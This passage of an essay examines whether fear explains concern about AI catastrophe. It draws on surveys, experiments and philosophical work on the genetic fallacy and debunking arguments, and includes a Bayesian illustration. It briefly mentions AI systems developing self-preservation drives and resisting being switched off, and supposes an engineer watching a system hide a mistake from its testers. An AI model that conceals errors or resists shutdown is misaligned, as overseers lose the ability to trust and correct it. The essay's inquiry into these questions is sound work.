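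Experiments can, in principle, give better evidence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

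The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. So alarming news seems to affect people's beliefs, but only slightly.

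It is much less clear that such headlines raise people's estimates of the risk by alarming them. A headline warning that AI could wipe out humanity is unpleasant to read, but it also suggests that somebody, probably an expert, believes this, and a reasonable person might raise their estimate for that reason alone. Since the control group read nothing, comparing the groups cannot show whether participants responded to what they learned or to what they felt. Hoes and Gilardi measured feelings toward AI in their second study, but their main text gives no result for them. Their question about capability was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely participants thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with impact.

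Their other results do not suggest that the public feels intense dread. Participants thought existential harms less likely than present ones, even after reading about threats to humanity. They also rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, as roughly equal to that of present harms and of benefits. People who consider a catastrophe no more momentous than biased decisions or lost jobs are unlikely to be showing probability neglect, at least while filling in a survey.

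Changing a message's tone would come closer to isolating feeling, but fearful and hopeful texts seldom make the same claims. A hopeful text usually adds that people can do something about the danger, which is information about how large the danger is. Vivid wording raises a similar difficulty. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI systems in humanlike terms may make speculative agents seem vivid and so contribute to fears about the future, but notes that the causal role of such descriptions still needs empirical study.

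In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who heard the case for concern at length. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

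Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Before the event, estimates had not differed significantly with familiarity. One would expect this pattern if arguments changed people's minds, because newcomers had the most to learn, but one might also expect it if fear did, because newcomers had had the least time to get used to the idea.

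Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that participants were updating their beliefs. But a frightened listener may also become more confident, and the survey had no questions about feelings. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, and its median estimate was already about 50%, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public.

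The evidence on whether people respond to a stated probability of AI catastrophe is mostly journalists' impressions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear the warnings as "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". A reader who treats Hubinger's "more than 10%" as an alarm may have understood it perfectly well, even though the reaction sounds like probability neglect. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and the comparison only works because of the number. Passengers board planes knowing that a few crash, but would refuse at one in ten because that risk is far too high.

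### Specialists

The people whose beliefs critics most want to explain, such as Coxon and Hubinger, have worked in the field for years, so a quarter-point change after reading five headlines is weak evidence about how they formed their views. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* found that academic AI experts felt more favourably about the technology than the public did and saw less risk in it. If the affect heuristic works on specialists as it does on others, it should lower most of their estimates of risk. In that case, a specialist's high estimate is harder to explain by the feelings common in the profession.

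*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and estimated a response rate of about 10%. Respondents rated how familiar they were with eight technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two groups disagreed mostly about what AI is or will become. Feelings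 could have led people to either view, but Field did not measure them.

The survey's most quoted result is that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker than it sounds, because 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Evidently, people can think a danger deserves researchers' attention without thinking it as likely as the strongest warnings imply.

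Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. One of those ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The better respondents knew it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Another is scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

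Field's abstract also misreports how many specialists know about instrumental convergence. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but according to the results section, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% therefore knew something about it, and an unstated number of the 63% had heard the name.

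Field found that the concerned specialists knew the arguments better, which counts against explaining their concern as vague dread in people who had never looked into the matter. But familiarity need not have caused the concern. Someone already alarmed by AI has a motive to read about AI safety, and Field deliberately invited safety researchers, who tend to be both concerned and well read. Their averages appear to come from just seven people, since every one is a whole number of sevenths. The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with everyday machine learning concepts, which a critic could cite with equal justification.

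Field's survey also included the closest thing to an experiment on specialists' feelings. Respondents each read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that described a vivid and emotionally resonant scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of the danger by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a *Wired* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. If vivid writing produces concern in specialists, those who read Aschenbrenner should have changed their ratings more than those who read *Wired*.

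Respondents became slightly more concerned overall after reading the texts, but the change was not statistically significant, and strongly contrasting texts had similar effects. Specialists rated Russell's text the most convincing. One respondent complained that a reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", so drama may put some specialists off. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, and groups of that size could easily have failed to reveal an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. The effect of reading a single passage is also weak evidence about what years of working among worried colleagues might do.

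Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined the reasons people give in conversation. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. Two models worked separately, and a third determined the final result. Two doctoral students later checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

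The interviews yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that do not follow from another disagreement. They then compared the kinds of premise that speakers disagreed about with the kinds they used most.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
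|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can never be made permanently safe, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones. It would be hard to attribute their disagreement to Yampolskiy finding extinction more horrible than LeCun does.

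The affect heuristic could still influence the forecasts themselves. A guest who dislikes AI may find a sudden leap in its abilities more plausible, and then argue sincerely from that forecast. Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express need not match the private reasoning that produced their opinions, and they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Their method sorts premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions, so it would not detect a guest's fear unless the guest turned it into an argument.

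A few guests offered psychological explanations of other people's concern. Two said that a century of fiction about robot takeovers had conditioned people to see a takeover as a logical progression. One attributed talk of existential risk to the status anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the smartest people around. Another compared the concern to a new religion, saying that believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. Optimists relied far more on arguments about the technology, and ten of them argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. On the other side, six guests blamed complacency and denial for the neglect of the danger.

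In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from both sides to see what would happen if they argued at length. They call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly on the question that divides them. The concerned participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

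According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured discussion produced little convergence, and the remaining disagreement was mainly about causes, forecasts and how to conceive of intelligence and control. If the concerned group's 20% estimate had come from a passing fright, months of discussion with well-informed sceptics should have lowered it considerably. A settled dislike of AI, or a settled liking for it, might survive such discussion. The collaboration is therefore evidence against panic as an explanation, but much weaker evidence against a stable attitude that affects how people weigh each new argument.

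### The missing experiment

For the public, the evidence suggests that alarming messages have a small effect on perceived danger and that feelings about AI are closely associated with judgments of its risk. It does not show how much of the effect or the association comes from feeling. For specialists, nobody has shown or ruled out that feeling produced their concern, so it is a guess to say either that Hubinger's estimate comes from fear or that fear had no part in it.

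None of these studies changed people's feelings separately from their information, and none varied the probability of catastrophe that people were told. One experiment could do both. Some participants would first watch a frightening film unrelated to technology, and others a dull one. All would then read the same calm summary of the arguments for and against expecting a catastrophe, except that the expert estimate of its probability would be 0.1% in half the copies and 10% in the rest. Finally, they would estimate the probability themselves and say what share of their income they would give up to remove the danger.

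If the frightening film raised the estimates, that would be the first clean evidence for the affect heuristic on this subject. Similar offers at 0.1% and 10% would point to probability neglect. Each group would need at least 300 or so people, assuming an effect about as large as that of the headlines.

Members of the public are easy to recruit in large numbers for an experiment, but AI safety researchers are not, and twenty minutes of film would hardly change a view that someone has held for ten years. Following people over time would make more sense for specialists. Researchers could ask several hundred students about their estimates of the danger, their feelings about AI and what they had read. They would do this at the start of graduate work in machine learning, before most students have formed a firm opinion, and every few months afterwards. If dread regularly appeared before the estimates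 rose, and before the students had met the arguments, the debunker's premise would look much stronger. If the estimates rose first and dread followed, the dread would look like a result of the belief.

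## Is it a fallacy to argue from the cause of a belief?

Even if psychologists ran those studies and found that feeling does produce concern about AI catastrophe, many people would object that the finding has no bearing on whether a catastrophe is coming, and would accuse the debunker of the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to the origin of a belief). This objection defeats the claim that the belief is false, but not the claim that it has lost some of its support.

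### The charge and its history

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler complained that Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout, meaning that it substituted psychology for logic. The name "genetic fallacy" is usually traced to a 1934 textbook on logic and scientific method by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) cites that book for the term's original, narrow meaning, which was confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who thought of the benzene molecule as a ring after staring into a fire and hallucinating two snakes seizing each other's tails. He then did experiments, so rejecting the ring structure because the idea came from a hallucination would mean ignoring the experimental evidence.

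Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms *context of discovery* and *context of justification* in 1938, as *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) explains. The first is the psychological process by which someone arrives at an idea, and the second is the argument that shows how far the facts support it. On this account, the genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating part of the first as if it belonged to the second. Later textbooks extended the term "genetic fallacy" to beliefs of every kind, but they disagree about its scope. Some count only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, while others also count attempts to support one. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a textbook chapter, defines it as advocating a conclusion "based solely on origin", which allows origins to count alongside other considerations.

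In 1941 C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, named the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining the error. He called it *Bulverism*, after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument."

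Bulverism and the genetic fallacy often occur together, but a person can commit either without the other. A Bulverist assumes that a belief is wrong, without necessarily treating its psychological causes as evidence against it. James A. Lewis comes close to this in his CSIS essay, unless his list of earlier panics is enough to show that the believers are wrong. Hamiel avoids Bulverism by arguing against the belief before explaining why people hold it.

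### Why one might ban such arguments altogether

Klement explains that these arguments are usually called fallacious because a belief's origin is irrelevant to its truth. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from looking at the mat or from a blow to the head. The Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* is particularly strict and argues that the history and psychology of a belief never bear on its truth, in ethics or astronomy. Fear of a superintelligence does not affect whether engineers can control it, just as an astronomer's depression does not change the path of the Earth-bound asteroid they found.

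C. S. Lewis adds that psychology is unnecessary for deciding whether a belief is true. His example is a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't test that conclusion by studying the man's wishes, and has to check the arithmetic. The wishes matter only if the figures are wrong, and even then they may explain the mistake but can't reveal it. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, rejects the idea of a genetic fallacy. But in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, a 2021 essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, he grants that someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore the fact that he was drunk when he learned it, or that he had a bet on the answer.

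Arguments from the origin of a belief have also been abused. Ward mentions a suggestion that the distinction between discovery and justification mattered to Reichenbach in the 1930s because it implied that a scientist's being Jewish had nothing to do with the validity of his hypotheses, and so ruled out any division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. Boudry gives the example of the tobacco industry, which argued against smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany had been the first country to ban smoking in public places. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose. Her motive is not evidence that the position is wrong, just as Anthropic's interest in attracting investors is not evidence that its products are safe.

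These abuses are easy because critics usually have to guess at causes. Klement observes that even the person who holds a belief usually doesn't know what caused it. A critic who wants to explain away an opinion can nearly always think of a motive, and the opponent will struggle to prove that it played no part. This practical argument is harder to answer than the logical one. It would justify a rule against genetic arguments in debate even if some were sound, much as a court may exclude testimony that juries tend to overrate.

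### When an origin is evidence

The argument from irrelevance confuses what makes a claim true with what gives a reason to believe it. A thermometer's reading doesn't cause a child's fever, but it is a good reason to think she has one. Likewise, the origin of a belief can be evidence about a fact it didn't cause.

In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology, Elliott Sober imagines deciding how many people are in his class by drawing a slip of paper from an urn. The urn holds a hundred slips, each with a different number. He draws 78 and announces that exactly 78 people are present. Anyone who knows how he got the number can reasonably infer that he is probably wrong. They can't *deduce* this, since there might happen to be 78 people in the room, but inference includes more than deduction. Sober therefore accepts that one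 cannot deduce whether a belief is true or false from its origin, but he holds that the origin can still be evidence about it. By contrast, his colleague Rebos counts the people in her class and gets 104. The number of people in the room influenced her belief, so learning how she formed it gives a reason to accept it.

Klement seems at first to contradict Sober. He argues that an unreliable source does not make a belief likely to be false. His example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is still right half the time. Sober's urn is just as random, yet Sober concludes that the belief he bases on it is probably false.

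Both are right, because their examples start from different probabilities. A class size of 78 is unlikely before anyone draws a slip, because it is only one of many possible sizes, and drawing the slip doesn't change that. If nothing favours either answer to a yes-or-no question, each starts with a probability of one half, and the eight-ball doesn't change that either. An answer from a random source should leave a person believing whatever they should have believed without it. Similarly, a successful debunking of belief in AI catastrophe only cancels the effect of other people's opinions. A reader who considered catastrophe very improbable before hearing any of those opinions will consider it very improbable again, and may wrongly conclude that the psychology has refuted the belief.

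A source gives us reason to lower an estimate below its starting point only if it does worse than chance. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, illustrates this with a driver who believes that her tank is full because the gauge reads full. If a friend finds that the wire between the tank and the gauge is broken, she should stop believing that the tank is full, but she has no reason to think it is empty. If the friend instead finds that the float was installed the wrong way round, so that an empty tank reads full, she does have a reason to think it is empty. The broken wire undercuts her belief, while the reversed float both undercuts and rebuts it. McBrayer criticises philosophers who call a process "off-track" without saying which they mean.

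Klement thinks that reversed floats are rare among the causes of belief. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe. To show that concern about AI is false, a debunker would have to establish that fear is a reversed float, leading people to expect catastrophe more often when none is coming than when one is. The experiments on affect give no evidence that fear works this way.

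### Replying to an argument from other people's belief

The strict view of the genetic fallacy would also rule out many arguments for concern about AI. Klement points out that one textbook defines the fallacy as condemning a belief because of its source, but justifies the definition by saying that a belief's origin is irrelevant to its viability. If that were true, defending a belief by praising its source would be just as fallacious, and nobody could cite Hubinger's years of work on alignment as a reason to listen to him.

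Klement defends this kind of positive argument. In an example from the early 2000s, he is confident that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember where he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form such beliefs at random, so he probably read it in a newspaper or somewhere equally reliable, and so it is probably true. He calls this "self-referential abduction" (abduction is inference to the best explanation). It argues that a belief is likely to be true because its truth best explains why someone holds it.

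People often reason about AI this way. They ask why researchers with so much to gain from the technology would say it could kill everyone, unless the claim had some merit. Coxon's insistence that his colleagues' fears were sincere invites this question. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more also invites it, since those employees presumably know more.

Someone who cites a belief as evidence that it is true can't complain when a critic explains the belief differently. Klement gives the example of a person who defends Christianity because so many people have believed it for so long. A critic may fairly reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. Similarly, if someone treats the researchers' worry as a sign of danger, a critic may fairly attribute the worry to affect. But if the reply succeeds, it defeats only that argument and leaves open whether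 the danger exists. To succeed, affect must be the better explanation, not just a possible one, and the surveys and conversations showed that nobody has established this for specialists.

Boudry gives psychological explanations more weight than this. He imagines a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone and turns out to suffer from persecutory delusions. Nobody would keep taking the suspicion seriously, even though the CIA might still be listening. Boudry is right about this friend, but mainly because the CIA taps very few people's phones. If the friend had recently defected from a foreign intelligence service, the diagnosis would discredit his word just as much, but a sensible listener would still think the phone might well be tapped.

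The same is true of Boudry's Ouija board, on which participants unknowingly push a cup that spells out messages. The discovery of their tiny muscle movements removes the evidence the messages seemed to provide for ghosts. People who then dismiss ghosts altogether do so because they had little other reason to believe in them.

### Arguments that outlive their source

In his 2008 LessWrong post *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that Soares discussed at Harvard, distinguishes the original cause of a belief from its current justification. The justification is all the evidence now known for and against the belief. When people cannot evaluate a claim directly, they can only judge its source. Someone who cannot work through the possible moves in a chess game can still trust the program Deep Blue because they understand how it searches for good moves. Where technical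 arguments exist, Yudkowsky gives them priority over "psychoanalyzing the personalities involved". He thinks it is fallacious to present an accusation about a belief's origins as decisive when the belief has other justifications. A commenter, Hal Finney, suggested calling the legitimate form of arguing from origins the "genetic heuristic".

McBrayer reaches a similar result by asking whether the cause of a belief is also the believer's evidence for it. A student might have first worried about AI after watching a film about murderous robots, but now rely on arguments about why capable systems might resist being switched off. If she learns that the film caused her initial worry, she loses no evidence, because she wasn't using the film as evidence. But if her only reason was that the film made catastrophe feel likely, she would lose that reason on learning how little such feelings indicate about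 the actual risk.

Yudkowsky is stricter with the student. He says people tend to find support everywhere for an idea they already have, so someone who discovers that a source was bad should doubt everything that came from it. He also warns against simply adopting the opposite view, which would be like trusting the reversed gauge. The film might have influenced which arguments the student looked for and how strong they seemed, and that possibility needs to be considered separately.

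Boudry and Yudkowsky both say that the origins of a belief stop mattering once the independent evidence is conclusive, as it is for benzene and for the harm of smoking. The evidence about AI catastrophe is far from conclusive, but the origin of the belief still need not decide the question. An inconclusive argument can provide some support, and other people's fear does not remove that support.

### The three conclusions

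The debunker's conclusion (a), that concern is false, doesn't follow, because a feeling that would produce concern whether or not it were true isn't evidence for or against it. Even if catastrophe probably won't happen, concern could still be true, because it is the belief that catastrophe is likely *enough* to deserve serious action. Someone who thinks a 5% chance deserves it can accept the entire debunking, return to an initial estimate of 5%, and remain concerned.

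Conclusion (b), that concern about AI catastrophe is less well supported than it seemed, follows when other people's concern was part of the support.

Conclusion (c), that people hold the belief without justification, depends partly on what justification requires. Klement describes reliabilism, a view many philosophers hold, on which a belief is justified only if it results from a process that produces far more true beliefs than false ones. On this view, if affect alone produced a commentator's concern, and affect is a poor guide to such dangers, his concern is unjustified, though he might still be right.

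### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much support a debunking can remove. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose a reader starts by giving AI catastrophe this century a 5% chance. She can picture this as 1,000 possible worlds, with catastrophe coming in 50 of them. She then learns that well-informed people are concerned. Suppose the probability that they would be concerned is 0.8 if catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it is not. They would then be concerned in 40 of the 50 dangerous worlds and 190 of the 950 safe ones. Of those 230 worlds, 40 are dangerous, so her estimate should rise to 40/230, or about 17.4%.

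Now a psychologist convinces her that affect would produce concern among well-informed people anyway, and she raises the probability of the reports in a safe world from 0.2 to 0.7. The reports would then appear in 665 safe worlds instead of 190. Of the 705 worlds with reports, 40 are dangerous, so the probability of catastrophe given the reports is 5.7%, and almost all of the earlier increase is gone. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the reports are if catastrophe is coming than if it is not, has dropped from 4 to about 1.14.

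This calculation favors the debunker. If affect produces concern in safe worlds, it presumably produces some extra concern in dangerous worlds too, so the 0.8 should also rise. Raising it to 0.9 gives a result of 6.3%. The 0.7 is also a high estimate, given how little alarming headlines changed the public's ratings. If affect raised the 0.2 only to 0.4, the reader would end at 9.5%, having lost well over half of the increase.

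No such adjustment takes her below 5% unless the reports are less probable in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If they had a probability of 0.8 in dangerous worlds and 0.9 in safe ones, her estimate would fall to 4.5%. This could happen because worry might lead people to take precautions that prevent the catastrophe, so that worried worlds would tend to be safer. But a critic could hardly use this to show the worry is misplaced, since the worry would be what made those worlds safe.

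Suppose the reader has also studied an argument for expecting catastrophe, and thinks she would be three times as likely to find it convincing if catastrophe were coming as she would be if it were not. This likelihood ratio of 3 gives the following estimates.

| What the reader relies on | Before the debunking | After the debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of other people's concern | 17.4% | 5.7% |
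| The argument | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Both | 38.7% | 15.3% |

The reader who relies on both loses 23 percentage points, about twice as many as the reader who relies only on the reports. The losses differ because they are measured in percentages. In odds, both estimates fall by a factor of 3.5, because both readers lose the same piece of evidence. The reader with only the reports is then almost back at 5%, while the reader with both is still at three times her starting estimate.

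The 38.7% figure was calculated as if the reports and the argument were independent evidence, which they often are not. If the researchers are worried because of the same argument, a reader who has already followed it counts it twice when she treats their worry as additional evidence. If their worry adds nothing to the argument, her estimate should have been 13.6% from the start, and the debunking should not change it. But if they understand the argument better than she does, their still finding it convincing is some further evidence that it is sound.

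### Who should change their estimate

Suppose a minister knows nothing about machine learning and became concerned because Hubinger and Coxon were. If affect turns out to explain their concern, she should revise her view the most, because she has no other evidence. C. S. Lewis's advice to go through the sum is of little use to her, since she cannot do this sum and needs to know whether the people who say they have done it are reliable.

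If an engineer has worked through the arguments and would give the same estimate of the risk had he never heard of Hubinger, learning that Hubinger was frightened gives him little reason to change it. He would have to revise it if fear had distorted his own judgment of the arguments, but showing that would require evidence about the engineer himself.

Most people are somewhere between the two and may not know where. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk heard an argument for concern from a man who obviously believed it, and probably few of them could say how much of the change in their estimates came from the argument and how much from his conviction. One way to find out is to write down the argument without mentioning who accepts it, then ask what estimate it supports. Yudkowsky warns that somebody who took an idea from a source they now distrust, and who still finds every bit of it right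 on reflection, should suspect that they haven't really reconsidered it.

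## When does the cause of a belief give a reason to doubt it?

An engineer who has worked through the arguments for AI catastrophe may still wonder whether fear made them seem stronger than they are. He can't abandon every belief with an unflattering cause, because every belief has causes, and most of them have nothing to do with whether it is true. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which causes give a reason to doubt a belief, mostly in debates about morality and religion.

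### The basic argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces debunking to two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Causal premise.* Some process explains a person's belief.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process is off-track.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

A process is *off-track* if it does not track the truth. Kahane's simplest example is someone who flips a coin to decide what to believe. Another is a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite. On some theories of justification, a belief formed by an off-track process can be justified as long as the believer doesn't know how it was formed. Kahane thinks it is not justified on any plausible theory once the believer finds out.

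In the case of AI, the causal premise is that affect explains concern, and the epistemic premise is that affect is off-track as a guide to catastrophe. Critics usually offer too little to establish the causal premise. Kahane points out that the full explanation of any belief includes irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that doesn't discredit his belief. A student might read a terrifying article about AI, lose sleep over it, and take a course in machine learning to find out whether it was right. Fear is part of why she believes whatever she believes afterwards. To debunk her belief, a critic would have to show that fear prevented anything she learned on the course from influencing it.

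Kahane also discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to these views, he may have later found good reasons for them and kept them for those reasons. But the disease may also have influenced what he accepted as a good reason, in which case those reasons don't remove the doubt. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities often make a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat the guess as established, and then treat the view as discredited. The LessWrong post that compares worry about AI to persecutory delusion does much the same.

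### Does the belief depend on the facts?

Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of "off-track". One way to make it more precise is to ask whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. If so, philosophers call the belief *insensitive*. The second premise of the argument in standard form, that affect would cause concern whether or not the danger were real, is a claim that the concern is insensitive.

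Egeland (2022) rejects the test in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, using an example from the philosopher Roger White. Jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match, so they justifiably believe that the defendant is guilty and was not framed. If conspirators had planted all that evidence, the jurors would still believe that he was not framed. Their belief is therefore insensitive, but it would be absurd to call it unjustified.

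Forecasts often fail this test if it is applied to the outcome instead of the risk. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain would have given the same figure whether or not rain fell that afternoon, because the morning's pressure readings would have been the same. Likewise, Hubinger would probably have written "more than 10%" in September 2026 whether or not AI goes on to kill everyone. It is fairer to ask whether he would have given a high figure if the risk had been low, for instance if experiments had repeatedly shown that advanced systems are easy to control. If he would have, that would be a good reason to doubt his estimate. Finding out would require a record of how specialists' estimates change when such results come in. The discussions between concerned specialists and sceptics, which produced little convergence, are a poor substitute, because people can reasonably be less impressed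 by an opponent's argument than by a new experiment.

Another test is whether the believer could easily have ended up with a false belief. Egeland describes a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to tell her about storks but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl could easily have ended up believing in storks, yet she seems justified in believing what her mother told her. If so, someone who learned about AI risk from a careful paper doesn't have to doubt her belief just because she almost clicked on a sensational video instead.

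Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, looks for an explanatory connection between a belief and the facts it is about. Suppose someone reads a book about events on a distant planet and believes it, then learns that the author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet. The reader should stop believing it, because nothing connects the belief to events there. A person whose idea of AI comes entirely from *The Terminator* is in a similar position. The film's writers in 1984 had no information about how today's systems work, so if the film's picture is accurate, that is a coincidence.

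Korman notes that if the connection required the fact to cause the belief, every belief about the future would be ruled out, since tomorrow's sunrise does not cause anyone to expect it today. One repair is to allow a common cause. The laws of nature, for example, explain both why the sun will rise and why people expect it to. An AI catastrophe, if one is coming, can be connected to present beliefs only through a common cause. The way developers train AI systems, or the haste with which companies compete, might bring about a catastrophe and might also lead observers to predict one.

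A feeling can be part of what connects a belief to the facts. Suppose an engineer watches a system hide a mistake from its testers, feels uneasy and raises his estimate of the danger. His unease carries information about the system. It would carry much less if it came from seeing a colleague look gloomy. So a critic who shows that a feeling caused someone's estimate still has to find out what caused the feeling.

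Korman warns that a requirement loose enough to allow beliefs about the future may also allow beliefs that a debunker wants to challenge. For instance, competition for investors could cause both reckless development and frightening publicity. Someone who believed the publicity but knew nothing about the reckless development would hold a belief that shares a cause with the danger, but that cause would support his belief only if it were part of his evidence.

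### Evidence of one's own error

Some philosophers doubt that the cause of a belief should trouble a person who has good reasons for it. Ronald Dworkin thought that someone who learns that his upbringing inclined him toward a well-supported belief can just count himself lucky. On this view, the belief's history doesn't matter because the evidence is as good as it was before.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) replies to Dworkin that if a person learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief. Her discovery is higher-order evidence and has nothing to do with the geography of Maine. On Dworkin's view she could ignore it, and Vavova thinks this is reason enough to reject the view.

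White's *You just believe that because* (2010) begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, so a causal explanation need not discredit a belief. According to Vavova, White thinks that when learning a belief's cause does give a reason to doubt it, the reason comes from something more ordinary, such as disagreement.

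The example they argue over comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried") and synthetic ones, while those at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction *because* he had gone to Oxford, and found this disturbing. White would say Cohen should instead be disturbed that equally intelligent and informed people disagree with him.

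If White is right, the claim that fear explains the specialists' belief adds little to what readers already know about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the concerned specialists put the danger at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A reader who trusted the specialists has a reason to lower her estimate when she learns of the sceptics' figure. She might lower it again after hearing that fear explains the specialists' figure. But if she believes that explanation mainly because calm forecasters disagree with the specialists, she has counted the same evidence twice.

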